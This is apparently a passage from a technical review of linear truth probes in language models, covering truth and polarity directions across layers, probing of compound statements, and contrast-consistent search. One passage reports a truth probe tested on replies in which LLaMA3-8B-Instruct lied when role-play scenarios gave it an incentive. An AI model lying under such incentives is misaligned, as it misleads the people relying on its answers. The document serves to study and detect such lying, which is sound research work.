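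### How the reversal changes from layer to layer

The lengths of the two directions also vary from layer to layer within a model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated ones, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

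They also calculated how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction, t_P | General direction, t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P |

These shares should be roughly proportional to h² and g². The equation then predicts reversed verdicts at layer 7, near-chance accuracy at layer 12 and correct verdicts by layer 16, which fits the probes' results.

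Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of a closely related model because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair of equally important directions as a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the change may occur at a different layer in larger ones.

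They also describe the early probes as capturing mainly the polarity of the sentence, which isn't quite right, because the probes capture the product of truth and polarity. A probe that captured only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the affirmative statements, which all have the same polarity, but the early probes were nearly perfect on them.

The choice of layer doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed LLaMA 30b at layers 52 to 60 of 60, long after the reversal should have disappeared if that model worked like Llama-3.1-8B. Their statements were more varied than a list of cities and countries, and LLaMA 30b is an older model, but nobody seems to have established which difference matters.

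### Whether weaker models lack a consistent truth direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault lies with the language model and not with the probe. They used the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues, trained four kinds of probe on the affirmative statements for each topic, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

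| Model | Successful topics out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The kind of probe hardly mattered in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that simple probes can find it when it exists.

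The trend is probably real, but the threshold for success, an AUROC of 0.5, is very low. A probe that guessed at random would exceed it on about three of the six topics, so four successes alone are very weak evidence. Six successes, or none, would each have only about a 1 in 64 chance of happening at random if the topics were independent. An AUROC of 0.51 also counts the same as one of 0.99.

By the same arithmetic, failure on all six topics for Llama-2-7B suggests that the probes ranked the negated statements backwards. If the activations contained no information about the truth of those statements, the probes would be guessing and would succeed on about three topics. Ranking them backwards requires that information. In the equation, a probe succeeds only if g is greater than h at the chosen layer, so it can fail even when the activations contain t_G.

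Poor transfer from one set of statements to another doesn't rule out a direction that works for both. In Vicidomini's results, Qwen2.5-1.5B would fail a transfer test badly, with an AUROC of 0.079, yet the same layer has a direction that works for both polarities. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on statements from other domains, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on each.

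The choice of layer also affects the scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. The model might have passed on more topics had they tested it a few layers later. For Llama-2-7B, the chosen layer clearly separated true from false statements on only one topic, Spanish translations.

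Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes might be creating the truth direction themselves. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers and trained probes on affirmative statements about classes of animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes depend on something the model learned in training. But a trained model also learns to associate Paris with France, and a probe that detected only this association would pass the same check. To rule this out, the check would have to include affirmative and negated statements together, because a probe trained only on negated statements can learn to use the association in reverse.

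Post-training can change the relative strength of the two directions without adding information the base model lacked. Laubrock took a probe trained on simple affirmative statements and applied it to negated ones, before and after fine-tuning on example dialogues. The probe's score, converted to AUROC, rose from about 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from about 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus 1.5. The base models already represented the truth value of the negated statements, since probes trained directly on those statements made no errors, but the probe trained on affirmative statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones in these models.

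Model capability therefore explains part of the pattern, since stronger models seem to give t_G more weight relative to t_P. But a probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up t_P because of its training data, and an ordinary probe does well once the data include enough negated statements. When Bürger and colleagues trained logistic regression on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, it correctly classified 94.5% of the statements on new topics. Their own method, which estimates t_G explicitly, reached 93.9%.

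### What the polarity-sensitive direction stores

In the worked example, the second number in the activation is 3 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −3 for both statements about Japan. This number follows τ·p, which logicians would call "truth XOR negation". XOR, short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things holds. "Paris is in France" is true and contains no negation, while "Paris is not in France" is false and contains one, so exactly one of the two holds in each case.

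A model has a plausible reason to calculate τ·p, which is the truth value of the statement with any "not" removed. To judge "Paris is not in France", the model has to determine whether Paris is in France before it can reverse the answer. On this account, the model calculates the XOR feature first and uses it to calculate truth. The order of the layers supports this, since t_P is strongest in early layers and t_G dominates in later ones.

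The model could still be looking up either whether the statement without "not" is true or, as Marks and Tegmark propose, only whether the two names are associated. For cities and countries, the two nearly always match.

Number comparisons help to show whether t_P encodes the truth of a statement without its "not" or the association between the things it mentions. A comparison such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" contains no "not", so if t_P encoded truth in this way in general, true and false comparisons should separate along it. Bürger and colleagues found that they separate along t_G but not along t_P. They interpret this to mean that the model treats these comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated. Association explains the result more simply, because fifty-one and sixty-seven don't belong together in the way that Paris and France do.

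The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model may represent its early verdicts about numbers along another direction, which an estimate of t_P based on cities, animals and inventors would miss. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false comparisons separated in one direction for "larger" and in the opposite direction for "smaller", so at least one model has a misleading feature for numbers too.

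### Whether the general direction is one feature

The same plane can also be described by two narrower truth directions, one for affirmative statements (t_A) and one for negated statements (t_N). Since t_A is t_G + t_P and t_N is t_G − t_P, either description can be converted into the other. Adding t_A and t_N gives 2t_G, so t_G might be just the average of two separate features.

The equation can't show whether the model uses t_G and t_P or t_A and t_N, because both descriptions fit the affirmative and negated statements equally well. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because of the number comparisons, which are grammatically affirmative. If the model had only t_A and t_N, true and false comparisons should separate along t_A, and so along t_P as well. They separate along t_G alone, which suggests that t_G can occur without t_P. This argument is reasonable but depends on number comparisons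 alone.

Even if t_G isn't an average of t_A and t_N, it could include other features that happened to match truth in the training data. Suppose a model has a feature that points from false to true for English statements and from true to false for French ones. If all the training statements are in English, the estimated general direction will be a mixture of truth and this feature. As before, if the feature has length f, the score for French statements is τ(g² − f²), so the verdicts reverse if f is greater than g. Balancing the training set for polarity removes only the features whose relation to truth changes with polarity.

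Bürger and colleagues found direct evidence that such extra features exist. When they removed both t_G and t_P from the activations for statements about cities, a probe could still separate true statements from false ones. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth within a single topic. They used equal numbers of statements from every topic to keep these features out of t_G as far as possible.

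How well a direction transfers to new data suggests how much of it is specific to the training data. Bürger and colleagues combined t_G with a separate polarity direction that adjusts the threshold for negated statements. Trained on the six topics, this classifier correctly judged 98% of comparisons with "larger" and 97% of those with "smaller". Logistic regression scored 90% and 87%, and its results varied much more between training runs.

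They then tried the classifier on replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave while playing roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. It correctly classified 95% of 104 clearly truthful or clearly false replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The model lied mostly in scenarios that gave it an incentive to, so the classifier might have detected the incentive rather than the lie. It classified about 90% of the honest replies from such scenarios correctly, but there were only six, which is too few to rule this out.

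*Social Priors* (2026) applied the method to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, estimating t_G from statements about cities and Spanish translations, half of them negated. The direction separated true from false statements perfectly within each polarity. Without adjustment, the same direction also ranked 200 new statements well in 15 models, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold that accepted only 1% of the false statements, it correctly classified just half of the true ones in the median model.

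## Conjunction and disjunction inside the model

A probe that handles "not" correctly may still fail on statements with two parts. To represent whether "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Poland" is true, a model has to judge each part, register that the connective is "and", and combine the two truth values accordingly. There are four cases:

| Parts | "A and B" | "A or B" | True parts |
|---|---|---|---|
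| Both true | true | true | 2 |
| Only A true | false | true | 1 |
| Only B true | false | true | 1 |
| Neither true | false | false | 0 |

The connective makes a difference only in the two middle rows. In the other two, the compound has the same truth value as both its parts, so a probe can classify it correctly without using the connective.

Combining two truth values is easy for a neural network. Let a be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and define b the same way for B. A neuron that outputs a + b − 1 when this is positive, and 0 otherwise, computes "A and B". Subtracting its output from a + b gives "A or B". According to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), this works if neurons can read each feature with only a small error on every input. It may not work if the true and false cases are merely on opposite sides of a boundary, because some of them could be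 extremely close to it. So even if a probe classifies single statements perfectly, the next layer may not be able to combine two of them.

### Single-statement probes on compound statements

Marks and Tegmark joined statements about cities with "both … and" or "either … or", making 1,500 compounds of each kind. To make half the conjunctions true, they made each part true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), since a probability of one half would have made only a quarter of them true. For disjunctions they used 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29). In LLaMA-2-13B, the representations of true and false conjunctions separated in later layers than those of true and false simple statements. We would expect this if the model judges the parts before combining them, but a longer sentence may just take more layers to process.

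Bürger and colleagues built similar sets of 500 compounds for each of their six topics. They trained classifiers on affirmative and negated single statements from all six and then tested them on the compounds. The table compares the results with their earlier test on single statements about new topics:

| Method | Single statements, new topics | Compounds, familiar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Their method, based on t_G | 93.9% | 75.1% |
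| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.3% | 69.7% |

Some of the drop may come from the threshold rather than the direction. Bürger and colleagues found that a statement's score along t_G shrinks as the statement gets longer. The squared score is very roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so doubling the length would divide the score by about 1.4. Their method includes a correction for this, which they describe as approximate.

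Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements on the same topic. For Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both. The probes did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

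The way the sets were built could also favour conjunctions. Bao and colleagues took their disjunctions from Bürger and colleagues, changing only some of the wording. On five of the six topics, both parts of a disjunction are about the same thing, for example that Malacca is in Malaysia or that it is in Vietnam. The two parts are never both true, so a true disjunction has one true part and a false one has none. A true conjunction has two true parts, while a false one has 0.83 on average. True and false statements therefore differ by an average of 1.17 true parts for conjunctions and 1 for disjunctions, so a noisy count of true parts would do slightly better on conjunctions. This could explain a small gap between the two, but hardly a large one.

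### How a probe can pass by counting

Suppose a probe ignores the connective and scores each compound by how many of its parts are true. The four cases then score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The calculations below are illustrations, not reported results.

On conjunctions alone, the true case scores 2 and the false ones score 1 or 0. On disjunctions alone, the true cases score 2 or 1 and the false one scores 0. The AUROC is therefore 1 on each set, even though the probe cannot distinguish "and" from "or".

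The problem appears when we pool the two sets. With equal numbers of all eight combinations of case and connective, the true compounds score 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the false ones score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Of the 16 pairs of a true and a false compound, the true compound scores higher in 12 and ties in 4. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

This is clearer with a fixed threshold. At 1.5, the probe classifies every conjunction correctly but only half of the disjunctions, because it labels those with only one true part as false. At 0.5, it classifies every disjunction correctly but only half of the conjunctions. Its accuracy on the pooled set is 75% at both thresholds, and no other threshold does better.

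The same probe's pooled AUROC would rise to 0.914 with the proportions that Marks and Tegmark used, because only 41% of the compounds in each of their sets have exactly one true part, instead of 50%.

Centring, which means subtracting each set's average activation, hides the problem completely because it in effect gives each set its own threshold. Marks and Tegmark centred their data this way. Their conjunctions have 1.41 true parts on average, and their disjunctions have 0.59. The threshold should lie between 1 and 2 for conjunctions and between 0 and 1 for disjunctions, so each set's average is a suitable threshold. After centring, a counting probe with a threshold of 0 would therefore classify every compound in both sets correctly.

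Bürger and colleagues found that adding conjunctions and disjunctions did not produce a significant third direction beyond the two for affirmative and negated statements, which they took as evidence that truth has only two dimensions in the model. This result doesn't show that the model applies "and" and "or". They centred each set separately, and after that centring, true compounds would differ from false ones along a single direction, whichever the connective, even if the model stored only the number of true parts.

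When they removed t_G and t_P from the training activations, probes trained on single statements no longer worked on other data. Adding conjunctions to the training data made the probes work again on both conjunctions and disjunctions. The model therefore has some information about compounds beyond t_G and t_P, but a count of true parts could also explain this result, since the count is higher for true compounds than for false ones with both connectives.

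### How a probe can pass by reading one part

A probe could do fairly well by classifying only the last statement in each conjunction or disjunction. In these sets, all of the true conjunctions and 41% of the false ones end in a true statement, so this method gives an accuracy and an AUROC of 0.79. In the disjunctions about a single subject, half of the true ones and none of the false ones end in a true statement, which gives 0.75 on both measures.

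This strategy would average 77.5% accuracy across all twelve sets of compounds from Bürger and colleagues, which is higher than any of their three classifiers. The classifiers' accuracies of 70 to 75% therefore can't show that they used both parts, although they may have used the first part and lost accuracy because of a badly placed threshold.

### Exact counts

A counting probe can't correctly classify some compound statements. "Exactly one of these two statements is true" is true when the count is 1 and false when it is 0 or 2. The probe ranks each true case above one false case and below the other, so its AUROC is 0.5. No other weighted sum of the two truth values can separate the true cases from the false ones either.

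Poulis and colleagues tested statements of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25, a probe trained on single statements about cities worked well on conjunctions. It also worked on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which is equivalent to a conjunction. It did much worse when the list contained five cities. Training on the two-city statements didn't help; that probe's AUROC on the five-city statements was only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contain information about whether these statements are true.

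With two cities, "exactly 2" is true only for the highest possible count. With five, it is true for a count of 2 but false for 3, so a score that rises with the count can't separate true statements from false ones. We would expect this failure if the two-city probe had learned to count matches. However, the five-city statements are also longer and harder, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge them. Even probes trained on the task started to do worse once the lists had three cities.

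Formal logic provides a different test, but not necessarily a better one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* included about 1,200 logical statements, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, also worked on these statements. But a model may have memorized a common law of logic as it would a fact about geography, without working through the law's parts.

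### Tracing the computation

Interventions can test whether the model itself combines the parts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that give the truth values of the parts. In one prompt, A is true, B is false and C is "¬A or ¬B", where ¬ means "not". The model has to complete "C is" with "True". If B is true instead, the answer becomes "False". The prompts cover 11 rules of logic, including De Morgan's laws, and about half of them require an intermediate result.

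They replaced the activations over one section of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time, to find where losing that section's information hurt performance most. The stated facts mattered mostly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. This order was the same in all four models and did not change when the expression came before the facts in the prompt.

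They also copied activations from the original prompt into the version with the changed fact. This restored the original answer mainly at the word giving the truth value, the end of the expression and the end of the query. On harder rules, the late layers tended to depend more on the words that state the facts, with an average correlation of 0.45. The models may therefore keep using the parts instead of relying on one stored value for the compound.

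These experiments are better evidence of composition than a probe's accuracy, because they show that the facts and the expression both affect the answer, and the order in which they do so. They don't show where or how the model applies "or", since Chen and colleagues did not determine what the small neural networks in each layer compute. The models also didn't have to judge any facts themselves, and the analysis covers only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. When the facts came first, these made up 75% of pairs for Qwen3-8B but only 38% for Llama 3.1-8B and 35% for Mistral-7B.

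A more direct approach is to look for the intermediate values in the model's activations. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) used expressions that join two truth values with a connective, where each value and the whole expression may be negated. The obvious procedure is to evaluate the two parts, then the connective, and finally the outer "not". If a model follows this procedure, some part of its activations should hold the result of the connective before the outer "not" is applied. Replacing that part with the corresponding activations from another expression should change the answer exactly as if the connective had given the other expression's result.

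The researchers trained GPT-2 Small to answer all the expressions correctly, then searched every layer for such parts. Because there are only 64 possible expressions, the model could have memorized the answers. Its perfect accuracy is therefore no evidence of composition, so the copying test is necessary.

### A test that depends on the connective

The probe itself can also combine features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe on the sum of the two may seem to detect a "red triangle" feature that the model doesn't have.

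Compounds carry the same risk. Suppose a probe counts the true parts and subtracts 1 if the connective is "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all eight combinations correctly. A probe trained on both kinds of compound could learn this rule from activations that store only the count and the connective. A better test would therefore work as follows:

1. Train the probe on single statements only, both affirmative and negated, and set its threshold on them.
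2. Take pairs of statements from different topics, such as a city and a chemical symbol, and join each pair with both "and" and "or". The model should be confident about each part, because uncertain parts only limit the probability of "A and B" to a range.
3. Use equal numbers of all four cases for each connective, and pool them without centring the two sets separately.
4. Report the results for each case as well as the overall accuracy and AUROC.

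Using different topics for the two parts prevents one from ruling out the other, as happens when both give a location for the same city. It also makes a feature that matches truth within one topic less likely to help with both parts.

Separate results for each case are necessary because different faults can produce the same overall accuracy:

| Compound | Counting, threshold 1.5 | Last part only |
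|---|---|---|
| "And", both true | right | right |
| "And", only the first true | right | right |
| "And", only the last true | right | wrong |
| "And", neither true | right | right |
| "Or", both true | right | right |
| "Or", only the first true | wrong | wrong |
| "Or", only the last true | wrong | right |
| "Or", neither true | right | right |

Both probes have an accuracy of 75%, but they fail on different cases. The pattern of errors would also reveal a model that treats "either … or" as "exactly one", because it would label disjunctions with two true parts as false. Such disjunctions make up about 17% of the true disjunctions in Marks and Tegmark's set and are missing from most of the sets that Bürger and colleagues built.

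The average score for each case also helps, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If the score follows the number of true parts, it should fall by equal steps as that number goes from two to one to zero. If it follows the truth value of the compound, it should drop only between two and one for "and", and only between one and zero for "or". The averages would show that the score follows the number of true parts even if the connective shifted all the scores by a constant that happened to put them on the right side of the threshold.

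## Contrast-consistent search: finding a probe from consistency alone

Most of the probes discussed so far were trained on statements that people had labelled "true" or "false". Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so CCS searches the activations for a direction that assigns them opposite values.

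### From questions to answers

The procedure starts with a list of yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?":

1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true, but the procedure doesn't use the information about which. For film reviews, the answers could be "positive" and "negative".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record the activation at the last token, usually in the last layer.
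3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same separately for the "No" texts.
4. Apply a linear probe to each activation. It computes w · h + b and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
5. Adjust w and b to minimize a loss that is low when p⁺ and p⁻ are confident and opposite. Burns and colleagues did this from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss.
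6. Answer each question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The average in the last step is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. As Fry and colleagues pointed out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, b therefore cancels out, and the answer depends only on w · (h⁺ − h⁻), the difference between the two texts along the probe's direction. The probe only has to rank the two texts in each pair, rather than separate all true texts from all false ones with a single threshold.

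Fry and colleagues also advise against reading CCS outputs as probabilities. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. On one set of questions, CCS was much more confident for the encoder than for the decoder, but its accuracy was 52% for the encoder and 98% for the decoder.

### Why the two groups need separate averages

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No", and the second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false:

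| Text | Truth value | Activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are cats mammals? Yes" | true | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "Are cats mammals? No" | false | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| "Are cats birds? Yes" | false | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| "Are cats birds? No" | true | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Without centring, a probe could use only the first number. It would give every "Yes" text a probability of 0.993 and every "No" text 0.007, which is confident and consistent but makes the answer to every question "Yes". Centring subtracts the "Yes" average, (5, 0), from each "Yes" text and the "No" average, (−5, 0), from each "No" text, which sets the first number to 0 in all four. Subtracting a single average of all four texts would change nothing, because that average is (0, 0).

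This works only because half of the questions have the correct answer "Yes". *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains that if "Yes" is always correct, the "Yes" texts are all true and the "No" texts are all false, so centring removes the average difference in truth as well. Suppose the second number is 3 for the "Yes" text and −3 for the "No" text of one such question, and 1 and −1 for another. The averages are 2 for the "Yes" texts and −2 for the "No" texts, so centring turns the numbers into 1 and −1 for the first question but reverses the signs for the second, giving −1 and 1.

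CCS tolerated a fair amount of class imbalance. Its performance dropped considerably once the split reached about 20/80 on film reviews and about 10/90 on a set of entailment questions. Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets, which requires labels. CCS would be poorly suited to an unlabelled dataset in which nearly every answer is "No", such as one used to search for rare failures.

### The two loss terms

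The loss for one pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the squared violation of the complement condition. The second, called the confidence term, is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Each rules out something the other allows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
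| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reach a loss of 0 on the consistency term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, and on the confidence term alone by rejecting both texts in every pair. Both terms are 0 only when the probe fully accepts one text in each pair and fully rejects the other.

### Which side is true

The loss is also 0 when p⁺ is 0 and p⁻ is 1. A probe that gets every question right therefore has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. In general, swapping "true" and "false" everywhere preserves negation consistency, because a statement and its negation still get opposite verdicts.

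The swap doesn't preserve conjunction, as one row of the truth table shows:

| | A | B | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | true | false | false |
| Swapped verdicts | false | true | true |

Swapping the verdicts makes a conjunction true when one of its parts is false, which breaks the rule for "and" and follows the rule for "or" instead. This inconsistency appears only when the row has one true and one false part, since swapping a row in which everything is true makes everything false, which is also consistent.

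CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify it in an appendix. Joining one statement from each group with "and" must give a false statement, so the group that the compound falls into is the false one. Joining the same statements with "or" must give a true statement, so as a check, that compound should fall into the other group. A probe that only counted true parts would tend to put both compounds in the same group, a sign that it was ignoring the connective.

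In their experiments, they used labels instead of the procedure. They scored both ways of assigning "true" and "false" on each test set and reported the better score. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023).

The procedure needs only one bit, so the probe doesn't have to be very good at conjunctions. If it classified each mixed conjunction correctly 60% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 conjunctions would give the right assignment about 98% of the time. A systematic error would be more serious, because adding more conjunctions wouldn't remove it.

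*CCS on Compound Sentences* trained CCS probes on single answers to questions about common misconceptions and tested them on pairs of answers joined by "both … and" or "or". For Llama 3 70B, accuracy was 76% on single answers, 75% on conjunctions and 61% on disjunctions. Random directions scored 65%, 57% and 55%, while probes trained with labels scored about 97% on all three. The post suggests that disjunctions did badly because "or" can mean "at least one" or "exactly one". If so, the check with "or" should still work, because the two readings agree when exactly one part is true.

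### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering reviews, news topics, entailment, short stories and general questions. They compared CCS with the models' own answers, which they calibrated by moving the threshold so that the models chose each answer half the time. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the models. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

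| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

It was surprising in 2022 that a method without labels could beat the models' own answers. But the average gain of 4 points closes only about a quarter of the gap to the labelled probe, and more than 60% of the gain comes from T5. Without T5, the gain would be a little under 2 points, and some of that could come from choosing the better of the two assignments. CCS's accuracy also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

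They also tried to separate what the models represent from what they output by putting absurd questions and answers in front of each prompt, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, but the other models hardly reacted to the prefix. UnifiedQA also behaved similarly when the prefix contained correct answers, so the strange format may have confused it rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. In addition, CCS was robust only when it used activations from the encoder. With activations from the decoder, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

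Another experiment gives better evidence that CCS doesn't just copy a model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks, and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before a product review. The output at the last token should then contain little information about the answer. A method based on that output scored 71.6%, and CCS scored 93.7%.

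Results on harder questions have been weaker. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared CCS with ICM, a newer method that also works without labels. Even with the best layer and the better assignment of "true" and "false", CCS scored 67% to ICM's 77% on school mathematics, 63% to 91% on common misconceptions, and 53% to 68% on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between assistant replies.

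### How much the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency loss. For each contrast pair, they subtracted one text's centred activation from the other's, then took the top principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. This method's average accuracy was 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. Scott Emmons concluded in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's performance.

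Simple arithmetic shows why they might. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Then

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻).

The variances are large when scores are far from 0, which resembles confidence. The covariance is negative when one score tends to be high where the other is low, which resembles consistency. So the top component also rewards negation consistency, although no term in a loss asks for it. Consider three directions and four questions:

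| What the direction follows | Scores of the "Yes" texts | Scores of the "No" texts | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 4 |
| Subject matter | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0 |
| A feature unrelated between the two texts | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 18 |

Subject matter varies far more than truth across the texts, but it is the same within each pair, so subtraction removes it. If the pairs differ in almost nothing but truth, almost any method will find it. Even random directions do fairly well, averaging 64% accuracy across five datasets in tests by Fry and colleagues, compared with 71% for CCS and 73% for the top component. Choosing the better assignment of true and false also raises these figures.

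Emmons suggests that CCS's small advantage in the original results may come from its adjustable b, which the top component lacks. The effect can't be direct, because b cancels when CCS compares the two texts, but b could still influence which w training finds.

The methods can find different directions even when their accuracy is similar. Fry and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between the CCS directions and the top component, compared with 0.78 between the directions from separate CCS runs.

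The last row of the table shows a weakness of the top component, which favors a direction with large variance even if the two texts in a pair are not opposites along it. For example, when Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, read the activations of Llama-2-7b at the full stop instead of the answer word, the top component scored 51% on statements about cities, 53% on product reviews and 56% on number comparisons. CCS scored at least 92% on all three. The second component scored 97% on the cities and 92% on the reviews, so the activations did contain the information, but along a direction with less variance.

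### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two loss terms, on five datasets where CCS works well. Their probes had no b, and their confidence term was small when either probability was close to 0 or to 1. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 30 random starts:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
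| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Product reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the confidence term reduced accuracy much more than removing the consistency term. The usual explanation is that the confidence term only prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. A test of this explanation prevented that in other ways, by fixing the length of w so that it couldn't shrink to 0 and by excluding directions along which the training activations don't vary. Accuracy with the consistency term alone still stayed between 58% and 77%.

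Their explanation is that a direction can look consistent just because little happens along it. Compare two directions on one pair:

| | Scores | p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term in the original loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 2 and −1 | 0.88 and 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| Direction 2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.276 |

Direction 1 gives the texts opposite labels, while direction 2 doesn't distinguish them. The consistency term is still lower for direction 2, because both of its probabilities are close to 0.5. The confidence term corrects this because it is lower for directions along which activations vary a lot. On the film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations.

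Centring probably also helps explain why the confidence term does so well alone. Once each group's scores average 0, a probe without b can't assign every text a probability near 0, which already rules out the (0, 0) solution that the consistency term is supposed to prevent.

Favouring high variance is a crude correction, though, because truth is not always a high-variance feature. Schouten and Bloem argue that what matters is how small the sum of the two scores is relative to the scores themselves. One way to measure this is

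Σ(s⁺ + s⁻)² / Σ((s⁺)² + (s⁻)²),

where Σ means adding up over all pairs. The ratio is 0 if the scores are always exact opposites, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. Direction 1 gets 1/5, or 0.2, and direction 2 gets 0.04/0.02, or 2, so the ratio picks the right one without a confidence term.

### Solving for the direction

Subtracting the denominator instead of dividing by it gives a simpler measure, since (s⁺ + s⁻)² − (s⁺)² − (s⁻)² = 2s⁺s⁻. The task is then to find the direction w, of length 1, for which the products s⁺s⁻ add up to the most negative total. If the rows of the matrices X⁺ and X⁻ are the centred activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, the quantity to minimize is

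wᵀ(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)w.

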